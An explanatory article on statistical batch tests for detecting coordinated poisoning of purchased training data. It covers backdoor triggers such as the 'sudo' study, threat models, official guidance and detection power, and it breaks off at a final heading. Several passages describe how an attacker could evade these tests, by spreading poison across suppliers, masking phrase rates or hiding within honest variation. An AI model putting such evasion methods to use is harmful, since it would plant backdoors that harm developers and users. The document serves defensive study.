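# Statistical tests on batches of training data for detecting coordinated poisoning

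## What is a poisoned batch, and how can one enter a training run?

Machine-learning models learn from examples, such as labelled pictures, questions with good answers and long runs of ordinary text. Developers get most of these examples from vendors, paid annotators and the web, and whoever supplies examples can alter them. *Data poisoning* means adding, altering or reordering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It is *coordinated* when the attacker chooses many examples together, from one source or several, to produce one effect.

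Coordinated poisoned examples have something in common, even when each looks ordinary by itself. A statistical test on a group of examples is meant to detect that common feature. Its chance of success depends on which group the developer tests and at what stage the poisoned examples entered the data.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a behaviour an attacker plants in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a harmless one that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic built. Their trigger was "sudo", a word that computer users type to run commands with extra privileges. They put it into training documents so that the model learned to produce gibberish after it, and 250 documents were enough.

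An attentive reader would catch documents full of gibberish, but subtler poisoning is harder to spot. Suppose a supplier delivers questions and answers about computing, and every answer to a question containing "sudo" is correct and ends with "Good luck!". Plenty of honest answers end that way, so no single pair looks wrong. The rate is odd, though, because honest writers might end only one answer in fifty with those words, whatever the question. A model that learns from enough of these pairs will end its answers with "Good luck!" whenever a question contains "sudo". The phrase is harmless, but an attacker could use a line of insecure code instead.

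The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's aim in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse across the board, and developers usually notice because standard measures such as accuracy fall. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few inputs the attacker chooses, while backdoor poisoning changes it on any input that contains the trigger. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker can't control the labels, so a poisoned picture of a dog is still labeled "dog". NIST considers these attacks more realistic and notes that they typically require more poisoned examples, which gives a tester more to detect.

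A developer who waits to examine the finished model may miss a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, explains that they stay dormant in normal testing. It describes the traditional ways of detecting them as computationally infeasible for today's large language models. The programme did not cover searching the data itself for poison, since many organisations receive a model without ever seeing its training data. A buyer of training data is in the opposite position, with all of the examples but no model yet.

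### From the supplier to the training step

Take a delivery of 10,000 of these question-and-answer pairs and follow it.

The supplier's annotators write the pairs, and an annotator, a manager, a subcontractor or an intruder in the supplier's systems can add poison at this stage. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders among the people with plausible access and annotation pipelines among the places they could use it. Some stages of training give more people this chance by design. NIST points out that developers may gather data from a large number of people for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's judgements of its answers. These stages also use far less data than the initial training on web text, so a single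 supplier can provide a much larger share of the data.

Somebody could then alter the file on its way to the buyer. The standard protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file does. The supplier publishes the hash, and the buyer recomputes it and compares the two. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that this check covers only what happens after publication. If an annotator poisoned the pairs before the supplier computed the hash, the hashes will still match.

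The buyer checks the delivery when it arrives. After that, the 10,000 pairs stay grouped and labeled by supplier only if someone makes a special effort to keep them that way.

Next the buyer's engineers remove duplicates, convert formats and merge the pairs into a pool with everyone else's data. Anyone who can write to that pool can now add or edit examples, and the checks made on the delivery don't cover those changes. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that the buyer protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives and keep it, where feasible, in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. It also recommends that the buyer verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

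Finally, the training program shuffles the pool and feeds it to the model in small portions. An attacker who controls the code can still interfere at this stage. NIST lists control of source code, including the random number generator, as a separate capability from control of data. It cites one attack, StingRay, that adds poisoned samples to every portion, and another that manipulates the randomness used in training without any poisoned examples.

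### Delivery batch and mini-batch

Researchers use "batch" to mean two different things. A *delivery batch* is a group of examples that arrives together from one source, before any shuffling. A *mini-batch* is the group of examples used in one training step, normally drawn at random from all sources. Shuffling scatters the examples in a delivery batch across many mini-batches, which removes most of the evidence of coordination.

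Suppose 100 suppliers each deliver 10,000 pairs, making a pool of one million. One supplier's delivery contains 200 poisoned pairs, the ones with "sudo" and "Good luck!", so the *poisoned fraction* of that delivery, written α, is 2%. The program shuffles the pool and divides it into 10,000 mini-batches of 100 pairs.

The corrupt supplier provided 1% of the pool, so a mini-batch contains one pair from this supplier on average. About 6,300 of the 10,000 mini-batches contain at least one. The 200 poisoned pairs are spread over roughly 198 mini-batches, nearly always one per mini-batch, and more than 9,800 mini-batches contain no poison.

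Before shuffling, someone who counted sign-offs would have found 200 questions about "sudo" in one place, with answers that all ended the same way. After shuffling, an analyst who opens one of the 198 affected mini-batches finds one polite answer among 99 unrelated ones, which is not evidence of poisoning. If the program reshuffles before a second pass through the data, the 200 pairs are scattered again, among different examples.

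Sorting the pool by supplier recovers the delivery batch, but this is practical only if each pair still carries a label with its supplier's name.

### Three threats

The simplest threat is a single corrupt source, which may be the whole supplier or one annotator who wrote 2% of the delivery. The poisoned examples all arrive in one batch, which makes this the easiest case to detect with a test on arrival.

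Several sources can also act together. If the attacker fully controls 20 of the 100 suppliers, the *corrupt-source fraction*, β, is 20%. The attacker can then spread the same 200 pairs across 20 deliveries, ten in each, which lowers α from 2% to 0.1% in each delivery. The model still trains on all 200 pairs, but a buyer checking any one delivery on arrival has only ten poisoned pairs to detect instead of 200.

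An attacker can also tamper inside the training system, after the data has been delivered. Tests on the delivery batches can't detect this, because those batches were clean when they arrived. The natural defences are signed storage and control over who can change the code. Statistical tests can help only if someone runs them later, on the stored pool or the mini-batches.

### Documented cases

As of October 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a contracted supplier delivered deliberately poisoned training data to an AI developer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre does write that research from 2025 found several organisations that had fallen victim to training data poisoning, but it doesn't name them or describe how the poison got in. It also writes that adversaries are already poisoning training data, and attributes this claim to joint reporting on AI data security. The NSA's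 joint sheet of that name mostly covers techniques that researchers have shown to be workable, and what they would cost.

Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases, none of them the fault of a contracted vendor. In 2016, users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it. Research in 2023 on Wikipedia and LAION, a large public image dataset, showed how small changes to widely copied resources could reach training data. The Russian-linked Pravda network places manipulated content where AI developers may later collect it. In the fourth case, a 2018 study, small changes to medical data misdirected a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

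Some people poison data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures before posting them. LeBigData's *Ils ont créé un poison qui détruit le cerveau des IA* covers Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to corrupted code in their pages. Both rely on automated collection from the web, where there is no contract between those who publish data and those who collect it.

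The best-known security failure at a training-data supplier was a theft. In spring 2026 Mercor, which hires experts to produce and check training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that attackers had broken in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. According to Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach*, the hackers shared internal messages, ticketing data and videos said to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Meta suspended its work with the company. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* adds that contractors filed five lawsuits over exposed personal data, and suggests that the clients worried most about rival laboratories learning how they train their models. Social Media Today raises the possibility that data integrity was compromised, but neither outlet reports that anyone changed a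 training example.

The Mercor breach should count as data theft rather than poisoning, which requires inserting data. It is still relevant to the threat of several sources acting together, because an intruder who exploits one library that many suppliers use could in principle reach many of them at once, without any supplier agreeing to take part.

The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret. A backdoor can go unnoticed because it does nothing until its trigger appears, and a developer who found one in purchased data would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

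### What official guidance asks of buyers

The NSA's joint sheet advises buyers to verify a dataset before taking it in, keep suspicious data out of storage, and digitally sign the dataset when it arrives. It also urges them to consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier. The certificate confirms only that the dataset contains no *known* compromised data, so it gives little assurance against a backdoor that the supplier has not discovered.

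The same agencies recommend using anomaly detection to find and remove individual data points that may be poisoned before training. Their separate advice on data drift, the change over time in the inputs that a working model receives, includes using statistical methods to compare the distribution of training data with that of test data. Comparing one supplier's delivery with trusted data would be a small extension of this, but the agencies do not suggest it.

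The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance comes closer. It dates from October 2025, and the list of changes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) includes advice to quarantine and test data among the key additions made in March 2026. It advises buyers to hold outside data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for poisoning and other problems, and move it to internal systems only once it meets a basic level of security. Quarantine is a good stage for a batch test because the delivery is still whole. The centre also describes training several models on different datasets or subsets and looking for a combination whose outputs differ from the rest. This in effect judges a dataset as a unit, but it requires extra training runs. The remaining advice is on procurement: due diligence on vendors, security terms in contracts, and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory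 of what went into a system. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025), a think tank report without official standing, sums up a similar approach as "Know Your Supplier".

Neither the NSA's group nor the Australian one specifies a test for a delivered batch, how many examples the test would need, or how many false alarms a buyer should accept. The NSA's group says that filtering data for large general-purpose models is a best-effort endeavour for which it cannot yet prescribe precise methods. NIST writes that detecting poison in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". It adds that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it.

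### What the defender can compare a batch with

To tell whether a delivery is unusual, the buyer needs something to compare it with. The best option is a *reference set*, data that the buyer trusts to be clean, perhaps because its own staff wrote it. The set has to resemble an honest delivery in subject and style, because a batch of medical questions will differ from a reference set of cooking questions even if the batch is clean. The buyer also needs good reason to trust the set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns, in its advice on testing models against historical data, that poisoned reference data would invalidate any comparison.

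Records of origin are the second resource. The NSA's group recommends a signed, append-only ledger that records each item's source, mainly so that an organisation can trace malicious data. A statistician can also use the ledger to sort the shuffled data back into groups by supplier.

Past deliveries from the same supplier are free and closely match the new one in subject, but suppliers also change for innocent reasons, such as new staff or new instructions. The NSA's group offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning in a working system: gradual change is more likely drift, and abrupt change is more likely an attack. However, innocent changes can also be abrupt, and the group's own list of them includes a data field that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker who adds slightly more poison with each delivery would also look like drift, and the earlier poisoned deliveries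 would become part of the baseline.

### One verdict or ten thousand

A *batch test* is a statistical test that produces one result for a whole group of examples. Applied to the delivery with 200 poisoned pairs, it might show that "sudo" and "Good luck!" occur together far more often than expected by chance, without having to identify which pairs came from an attacker and which from an honest writer.

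A *per-example filter* decides separately whether to keep or remove each example, so it makes 10,000 decisions about the same delivery. One early filter in NIST's survey adds a sample to the training set, checks whether the model's accuracy drops, and removes the sample if so. The "Good luck!" pairs would probably pass this filter, since a correct answer with a pleasant ending doesn't lower accuracy.

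The two differ in the kind of result they produce, regardless of what data they use. Activation Clustering, another method in the survey, groups all the training examples by how a model represents them internally, since the poisoned ones may form their own cluster. Although it uses the whole collection, it is a filter because its purpose is to pick out individual examples for removal.

The harm a mistake does also depends on whether the verdict covers one example or a whole batch. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that detection methods with many false positives remove legitimate but unusual examples and make the data less diverse. A filter wrongly removes one example at a time, but a buyer who acts on a wrong verdict from a batch test sends back 10,000 good examples and accuses an honest supplier.

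## How does a statistical test judge a batch?

A batch test starts by assuming that the delivery and the reference set are both random samples from the same distribution, meaning the same overall mix of examples. Statisticians call this assumption the *null hypothesis*. Two samples from the same distribution still differ a little by chance. The buyer therefore measures how much the delivery differs from the reference set and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If chance would rarely do so, the delivery deserves a closer look. This kind of comparison is called a *two-sample test*.

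### Building the test

The buyer first turns every example into numbers. The simplest option is one score per example, such as the length of an answer. Another is a category, such as whether the answer ends with "Good luck!". The most detailed is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or image, so that similar items get similar numbers. A test can only detect poisoning that changes the numbers it uses, so a test on answer length can't detect a strange line of code that leaves the length unchanged.

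Next, the buyer chooses how to measure the difference between the two sets. If each example has one score, the measure could be the average score in the batch minus the average score in the reference set.

The buyer then needs to know how large the difference gets by chance. A *permutation test* estimates this without assuming anything about the shape of the data. The buyer pools the two sets, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference again. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, so the real division should look like any of the random ones.

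The last step is to apply a threshold, which the buyer sets in advance by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate. At 5%, a common choice, the buyer flags the delivery only if its difference is among the largest 5% of those the divisions produce.

### A permutation test by hand

Suppose three reference examples score 1, 2 and 3, and three examples from the batch score 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, so the difference is 6.

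There are 20 ways to divide six scores into a reference group of three and a batch group of three. Only the real division gives a difference of 6. The next largest difference, about 3.3, comes from swapping the 3 and the 7. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 1 in 20, or 0.05, which just meets a 5% threshold, so the buyer flags the batch.

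This version is one-sided because it counts only divisions in which the batch scores higher. A buyer who is equally suspicious of low scores must also count the opposite division, with 1, 2 and 3 in the batch group. The p-value is then 0.10, and the batch passes. The buyer has to choose a version before looking at the scores, because choosing afterwards would double the false alarm rate.

Six examples can never give a one-sided p-value below 0.05, because even if the batch had scored 700, 800 and 900, the real division would still be one of 20 possible divisions.

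Larger sets have too many divisions to list, so the buyer tries a random selection. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images in batches, gives the standard method. The buyer tries R random divisions, counts those with a difference at least as large as the real one, adds one for the real division itself, and divides by R + 1 to get the p-value. With 99 random divisions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

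This procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any measure of difference, as long as clean examples are independent draws from one distribution. But a badly chosen measure lowers the test's *power*, the probability that it flags a poisoned batch.

### What four kinds of test detect and miss

*Rank tests* replace each score with its position in the sorted list of all scores. In the example above, the batch holds positions 4, 5 and 6, the highest possible. A score of 9,000 would have no more influence than the 9, so a few odd examples can't produce an alarm by themselves. Rank tests work well when poison moves many scores in the same direction. They can miss poison that raises some scores and lowers others, because the changes cancel out, and they miss anything the score doesn't measure. An attacker who knows the score can also choose poison that keeps the ranks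 looking normal.

*Tests on category counts* suit the "Good luck!" delivery from the previous section. About 196 of the delivery's 9,800 honest answers end with the phrase, at the honest rate of one in fifty, and the 200 poisoned pairs bring the total to 396. A reference set of 10,000 honest pairs would contain about 200. If both sets had the same underlying rate, the buyer would expect 298 in each. The chi-squared test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results, including those for answers without the phrase. The total here is about 66. It would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so 66 is very strong evidence that the underlying rates differ.

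The buyer gets this result only if they think to count that phrase. An attacker could also delete "Good luck!" from most of the honest answers, which would bring the total back to about 200. A table showing how often the phrase appears with and without the word "sudo" would still reveal the poison, but the buyer doesn't know the trigger and would have millions of pairs of words and phrases to check.

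*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, needs no list of suspicious features. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k that takes two examples and returns a number for how similar they are. The formula is:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two examples drawn independently from the reference distribution, y and y′ are two drawn from the batch's distribution, and E means the average over all such draws. The first term is the average similarity between two reference examples, the second between two batch examples, and the third between a reference example and a batch example. The third term counts twice to balance the other two. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. If examples resemble their own group more than the other, the total is positive.

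The six scores from the permutation test show how this works. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With its width set to 1, it gives 0.61 for scores one apart, 0.14 for scores two apart and almost nothing for scores four apart. The average similarity is 0.45 among 1, 2 and 3, the same among 7, 8 and 9, and almost zero between the groups. The estimate of MMD² is therefore about 0.90. Dividing the scores into 1, 3, 8 and 2, 7, 9 gives about −0.45. Estimates from small samples can be negative even though the true value can't. The buyer then runs the permutation test on MMD² as before.

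For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in theory it can detect any difference. In practice, noise in a finite batch hides small differences, and poison in a mostly honest delivery produces a very small one. If 2% of the batch is poisoned, MMD² is 0.02² times what it would be for a batch made entirely of poison, or 2,500 times smaller. The test also works poorly if the kernel is so narrow that no two examples count as similar, or so wide that they all do.

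In a *classifier test*, the buyer labels each example "reference" or "batch", trains a classifier on half of the data, and measures how well it predicts the labels of the other half. If the two sets have the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out examples, half from each set, accuracy would exceed about 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. The test can detect combinations that nobody thought to list, such as "sudo" with "Good luck!". The buyer can reasonably start by reading the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the batch.

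The classifier test is again weak when only a small share of the delivery is poisoned. Even a perfect classifier can't distinguish the honest part of the delivery from the reference set, so if 2% of the delivery is poisoned, the best possible accuracy is 51%. With 1,000 held-out examples, the test would usually miss so small a difference from chance. The classifier also has to find the pattern using only half of the data.

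### The dispute over MMD

The best-documented argument about how well these tests work concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. These attacks don't change the training data, but the statistical problem is the same because the defender has a group of examples and wants to know whether it differs from clean data.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues reported that MMD could detect adversarial examples in datasets of handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. For each attack, they compared samples of clean and altered examples 200 times, using a Gaussian kernel and a 5% threshold. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests found a difference. Fifty altered examples were usually enough, though one attack needed only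 ten and another, on a neural network that reads digits, needed 100. An attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel per digit, escaped detection even with 500 altered examples. Clean samples passed about 95% of the time, as expected with a 5% threshold.

The result didn't hold up against a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with their own method, which searches for a very small change that still makes the model misclassify the image. With 100 images, MMD found no significant difference. On CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, it found none even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this kind defeat their approach,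 though the attacker needs more computation.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) reran the Gaussian test on CIFAR-10 photographs with six attacks and found that it failed. The 2017 test had caught one of the six, a simple, fast attack, on handwritten digits with 50 examples. The changes to the digits were several times larger, which partly explains the different result. Photographs are also more varied than digits, so comparing raw pixels reveals less about them.

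Gao's group thought the earlier tests had three faults and made a change to address each one. The first fault was the kernel, which compared pixels. The group instead compared the numbers in the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier, which represent what a picture shows. Altered pictures look normal to a person, but their numbers in this layer are unusual.

They also stopped using a kernel with fixed settings and instead used part of the data to tune it for power. The tuning maximised MMD² divided by its standard deviation, so that the difference stood out as far as possible from the noise. They then ran the test on the rest of the data. This split is essential because a kernel tuned and tested on the same examples would pick up accidental differences and produce false alarms.

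The remaining fault was the assumption that examples are independent. An attacker may make four altered versions of one photograph, which carry less information than four separate photographs. An ordinary permutation test treats them as separate, so it underestimates how much the difference varies by chance and raises too many false alarms. Gao's group replaced the permutation test with a *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies each example's contribution by a random number. Neighbouring examples get similar numbers, so the simulated differences keep the dependence in the data.

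The test was tuned on sets of 500 images and evaluated on 100 fresh subsets, and the whole process was repeated 20 times. At a 5% threshold, it had higher power against each of the six attacks than any of six existing two-sample tests, which included classifier tests. Its false alarm rates on two further image collections were 5.3% and 4.9%, so the extra power didn't come from flagging everything.

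The improved test still needs a fairly large batch that contains mostly altered images. Zhou and colleagues found that its power on CIFAR-10 was 83% with 50 altered images and 29% with ten. They argue that MMD mainly compares the centres of two groups, while adversarial images often differ from clean ones in their spread. Their alternative, variance discrepancy, calculates each group's spread as the average similarity of an example to itself minus the average similarity between two different examples. It then squares the difference between the two spreads. In their main experiment, it detected every batch of ten altered images.

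Batches that mix clean and altered images are closer to the poisoning problem. When ten of 50 images were altered, variance discrepancy flagged 78% of batches, while Gao's test flagged 5%, no more than the false alarm rate. In a separate experiment, 2% of the 1,000 images in each batch were altered, the same as the poisoned fraction of the sample delivery. Zhou's combined test, which adds a second measure of local instability, flagged 11% of those batches. But the reference set in that experiment contained only 100 images, which limits how much a larger batch can help.

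It is unclear how far these results apply to training data. Gao and colleagues describe a company whose competitor conspires with some of its annotators to poison a dataset, and propose their test for finding the reliable annotators. Zhou and colleagues suggest using theirs to vet data from third parties. But both ran their experiments on images altered to fool an already trained classifier, and such images are unusual by design in the features that the classifier uses. A correct answer that ends with "Good luck!" need not be unusual in any embedding. Tests built for poisoning itself are more recent. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proposes one called the Conformal Separability Test.

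### Why honest suppliers fail

All of these tests check whether two distributions are identical. Two honest suppliers almost never have identical distributions, because they employ different people, follow different style guides and receive different questions.

Suppose an honest supplier's writers are slightly friendlier than average and end 2.5% of answers with "Good luck!" instead of 2%. In 1,000 pairs, that means about 25 sign-offs, against 20 in an equally large reference set. The chi-squared total is 0.6, far below the threshold of 3.84, so the supplier passes. With 10,000 pairs in each set, the counts are 250 and 200, the total is 5.7, and the supplier fails. The test works correctly in both cases, since the rates do differ. Collecting more data makes the test more likely to detect poison, but also more likely to flag harmless habits.

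Zhou and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem. They tested clean pictures from CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, in batches of 50 against CIFAR-10 itself. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, their two measures flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the clean batches. A classifier test would probably do worse on text from two suppliers, because it could tell the suppliers apart by spelling conventions or formatting alone.

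They propose testing whether the distributions are close enough rather than identical, an approach known as closeness testing. They raised the threshold until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches failed, and both measures still detected more than 99% of batches made up entirely of altered images. This result is encouraging only for large differences, and a batch with 2% poison may well differ less from the reference set than one honest supplier's data differs from another's.

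To set such a threshold, the buyer can take 19 earlier deliveries from the same supplier that it believes are clean, and measure how far each one is from the reference set. If the new delivery is further away than all 19, it is the most extreme of 20, so its p-value is 0.05. This is the permutation test applied to whole deliveries instead of single examples. It allows for the supplier's normal variation, but a p-value of 0.01 requires 99 past deliveries. Similarly, if five annotators wrote all 10,000 pairs in a delivery, the buyer should shuffle annotators rather than pairs, because each person's habits affect thousands of answers.

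Allowing for honest variation reduces the test's power. If the supplier's past rates of "Good luck!" ranged from 1.5% to 3%, the sample delivery would still stand out at almost 4%. With 50 poisoned pairs instead of 200, the rate would be about 2.5%, which falls within the usual range. Measures that barely vary among honest suppliers help with this problem. Honest suppliers may differ in how often they write "Good luck!", but it would be strange for any of them to write it mainly after questions about "sudo".

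Matched tasks remove another source of innocent differences. The buyer can send the same 500 questions to several suppliers and compare only those answers, so that a difference in subject can't cause an alarm. If that is too expensive, the buyer can sort existing deliveries by topic and compare answers within each topic. Grosse and colleagues found that comparing within classes can also make a test more sensitive. For one attack on handwritten digits, separating the digits by label cut the number of altered examples the test needed from 100 to 50. A serious weakness of shared questions is that a supplier who poisons only "sudo" answers will pass if none of the 500 questions contains "sudo". A supplier who recognises the shared questions can also answer them honestly and put the poison elsewhere.

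### False alarms over many deliveries

Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 deliveries, of which 10 are poisoned. The test has 90% power, so it flags 9 of the 10 poisoned deliveries. Its false alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags about 10 of the 990 clean ones. Slightly more than half of the alarms are therefore false.

When poisoned deliveries are rare, most alarms can be false. A p-value of 0.01 means that a clean delivery would look at least this strange one time in a hundred, not that the delivery has a 99% chance of being poisoned. If one delivery in 1,000 were poisoned, a test that flags p-values of 0.01 or below would raise about 10 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Poisoning is probably at least this rare for buyers of training data, given how few cases are public.

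An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before any accusation. A second test on new examples from the same supplier would remove most alarms caused by bad luck, since only 1% of clean deliveries would fail again by chance. It wouldn't help an honest supplier with an unusual style, whose examples would fail every time.

The buyer can also make the threshold stricter with the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 deliveries below 5%, the buyer flags only deliveries with a p-value of 0.00005 or less. A permutation test needs at least 19,999 random divisions to produce a p-value that small, which is easy for a computer. A comparison with past deliveries would need at least 19,999 of them, which no supplier could provide. The stricter threshold also lets more poisoned deliveries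 through.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent them all. The buyer sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false share at 10% or less, the buyer compares the smallest with 0.0001, the next with 0.0002, and so on up to 0.1. The buyer then finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags that delivery and every one before it. If the tenth p-value is below 0.001 and no later one is below its limit, the buyer investigates ten deliveries and can expect about one to be clean. This suits a buyer who can tolerate a few wasted investigations.

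Both corrections assume that the p-values of clean deliveries are valid, but honest differences between suppliers break that assumption. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also depends on how the tests relate to one another. If the buyer compares all 1,000 deliveries with the same reference set and that set is unusual, many honest suppliers can fail together.

The problem also occurs within a single delivery. A buyer who counts 200 different phrases and tests each at 5% will get about 10 false alarms from a clean delivery. The buyer can instead use the largest of the 200 differences as the measure for the whole delivery, and recalculate that maximum for each random division. This gives one p-value and automatically accounts for phrases that tend to occur together. Zhou and colleagues also combine their two measures before testing. They estimate from clean data how strongly the measures are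 correlated, give less weight to the overlap, and run one permutation test on the result.

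## How much poison must a batch contain before a test can detect it?

Whether a test on a batch's average score can detect poisoning depends on how many examples the batch contains, what share of them are poisoned, and how far the poisoned examples' scores are from the clean ones. A short formula combines these quantities and also shows how much shuffling weakens the signal.

### The strength of the signal

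Suppose the buyer gives every example a score, such as the length of the answer. Clean scores have an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far a typical score lies from the average. Poisoned examples score higher by d standard deviations on average. If they make up a fraction α of the batch, the expected average of the whole batch is:

(1 − α)μ + α(μ + dσ) = μ + αdσ

The poison therefore moves the average by αdσ. Chance moves it too. The average of n independent scores typically misses its expected value by σ/√n, which statisticians call the *standard error*. Dividing the shift by the standard error gives the strength of the signal:

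z = αd√n

When z is 1, the poison moves the average about as much as chance typically does, so the buyer can't tell the two apart.

The required z depends on the error rates the buyer will accept. For a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the buyer flags a batch only if its average is at least 3.09 standard errors above the clean average, which happens by chance to one clean batch in 1,000. The average of a poisoned batch also varies by chance, but around z instead of zero. For 90% of poisoned batches to land above 3.09, z must be 1.28 higher than that, or about 4.4.

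Solving for n gives (4.37 / αd)². With d = 1, the buyer needs these numbers:

| Poisoned fraction (α) | Examples needed | Poisoned examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77 | 38 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 190 |
| 2% | 48,000 | 960 |
| 1% | 191,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 19 million | 19,000 |

Each time the poisoned fraction halves, the buyer needs four times as many examples. The delivery of 10,000 pairs with 2% poison is much too small for a score with d = 1. Its z is 2, so the test would flag it only about 14% of the time.

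A better score can make up for a small batch, since doubling d has the same effect as quadrupling n. For example, a buyer who thinks to check for "Good luck!" can score each answer 1 if it ends with the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Honest answers then average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and every poisoned answer scores 1, so d is 7. For the same delivery, the formula now gives a z of 14.

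The chi-squared total for this delivery was 66, which corresponds to a z of about 8 (its square root). The formula gives 14, which is too high for two reasons. It assumes that the buyer knows the clean average exactly, but the chi-squared test estimated it from 10,000 reference pairs. It also assumes that the poison barely changes the spread of the scores, but 200 extra sign-offs increase it noticeably.

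### Where the formula is too optimistic

A small reference set limits the test however large the delivery is. With m reference examples, the formula becomes:

z = αd / √(1/n + 1/m)

If m is 10,000, α is 1% and d is 1, z cannot exceed 1, however large the delivery is. The buyer would need at least 191,000 reference examples for z to reach 4.4, and twice that if the delivery and the reference set were the same size.

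The formula also treats the examples as independent. Suppose five annotators wrote 2,000 pairs each, and differences between annotators account for 1% of the variance in the scores. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (2,000 − 1) × 0.01, or about 21. The 10,000 pairs then provide as much information about the average as 476 independent ones, and z falls to less than a quarter of its original value.

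Differences between honest suppliers limit what the test can detect, however much data it has. Suppose the averages of honest suppliers vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05σ. In a very large delivery, the standard error almost disappears but this variation remains, so z can't exceed αd / 0.05. For z to reach 4.4, αd must be at least 0.22. With d = 1, an attacker can therefore poison a fifth of a delivery of any size and still have a fair chance of passing.

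The table therefore shows the best a buyer can do. The figure of 19 million examples for 0.1% poison is mostly of theoretical interest, because the poison would move the average by only a thousandth of a standard deviation.

### What shuffling does to the signal

Since α is the number of poisoned examples k divided by n, the formula can also be written as:

z = kd / √n

In this form, every clean example added to the group weakens the signal, so the best group to test is the smallest one that contains all the poison.

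Suppose a delivery of 1,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, with d = 1. Its z is 250 / √1,000, or about 7.9, so the test will almost certainly flag it. The training program then mixes the delivery into a pool of one million examples and divides the pool into 1,000 mini-batches of 1,000.

| Group tested | Poisoned examples | z |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery, before shuffling | 250 | 7.9 |
| An average mini-batch | 0.25 | 0.008 |
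| The whole pool | 250 | 0.25 |

Some mini-batches get more than their share of the poison by chance, but the worst of them probably contains about three poisoned examples, which gives a z of 0.1. Adding up the evidence from all the mini-batches doesn't help either, because that is the same as testing the whole pool. The pool's z is 0.25, so the test flags it about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a clean pool.

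The comparison makes the poisoned delivery look slightly easier to detect than it is, because a buyer who tests by source has to run many tests. With 1,000 suppliers and an overall false alarm rate of 0.1%, the Bonferroni correction raises the required z from 4.4 to about 6.0. The delivery's z of 7.9 would still exceed that. If honest suppliers vary by 0.05σ, however, its z falls to 4.2, and the test would flag it 87% of the time without the correction but less than half the time with it.

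Nearly all of the test's power therefore comes from testing one source at a time, either before shuffling the data or after sorting the pool back into deliveries. A developer who knows which annotator wrote each example can do better by testing each annotator's work separately. If one person wrote 400 of the 1,000 examples, including all 250 poisoned ones, z for that person's work is about 12.5. The advantage shrinks when the attacker spreads the 250 poisoned examples over many sources.

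### An attack that needs 250 documents

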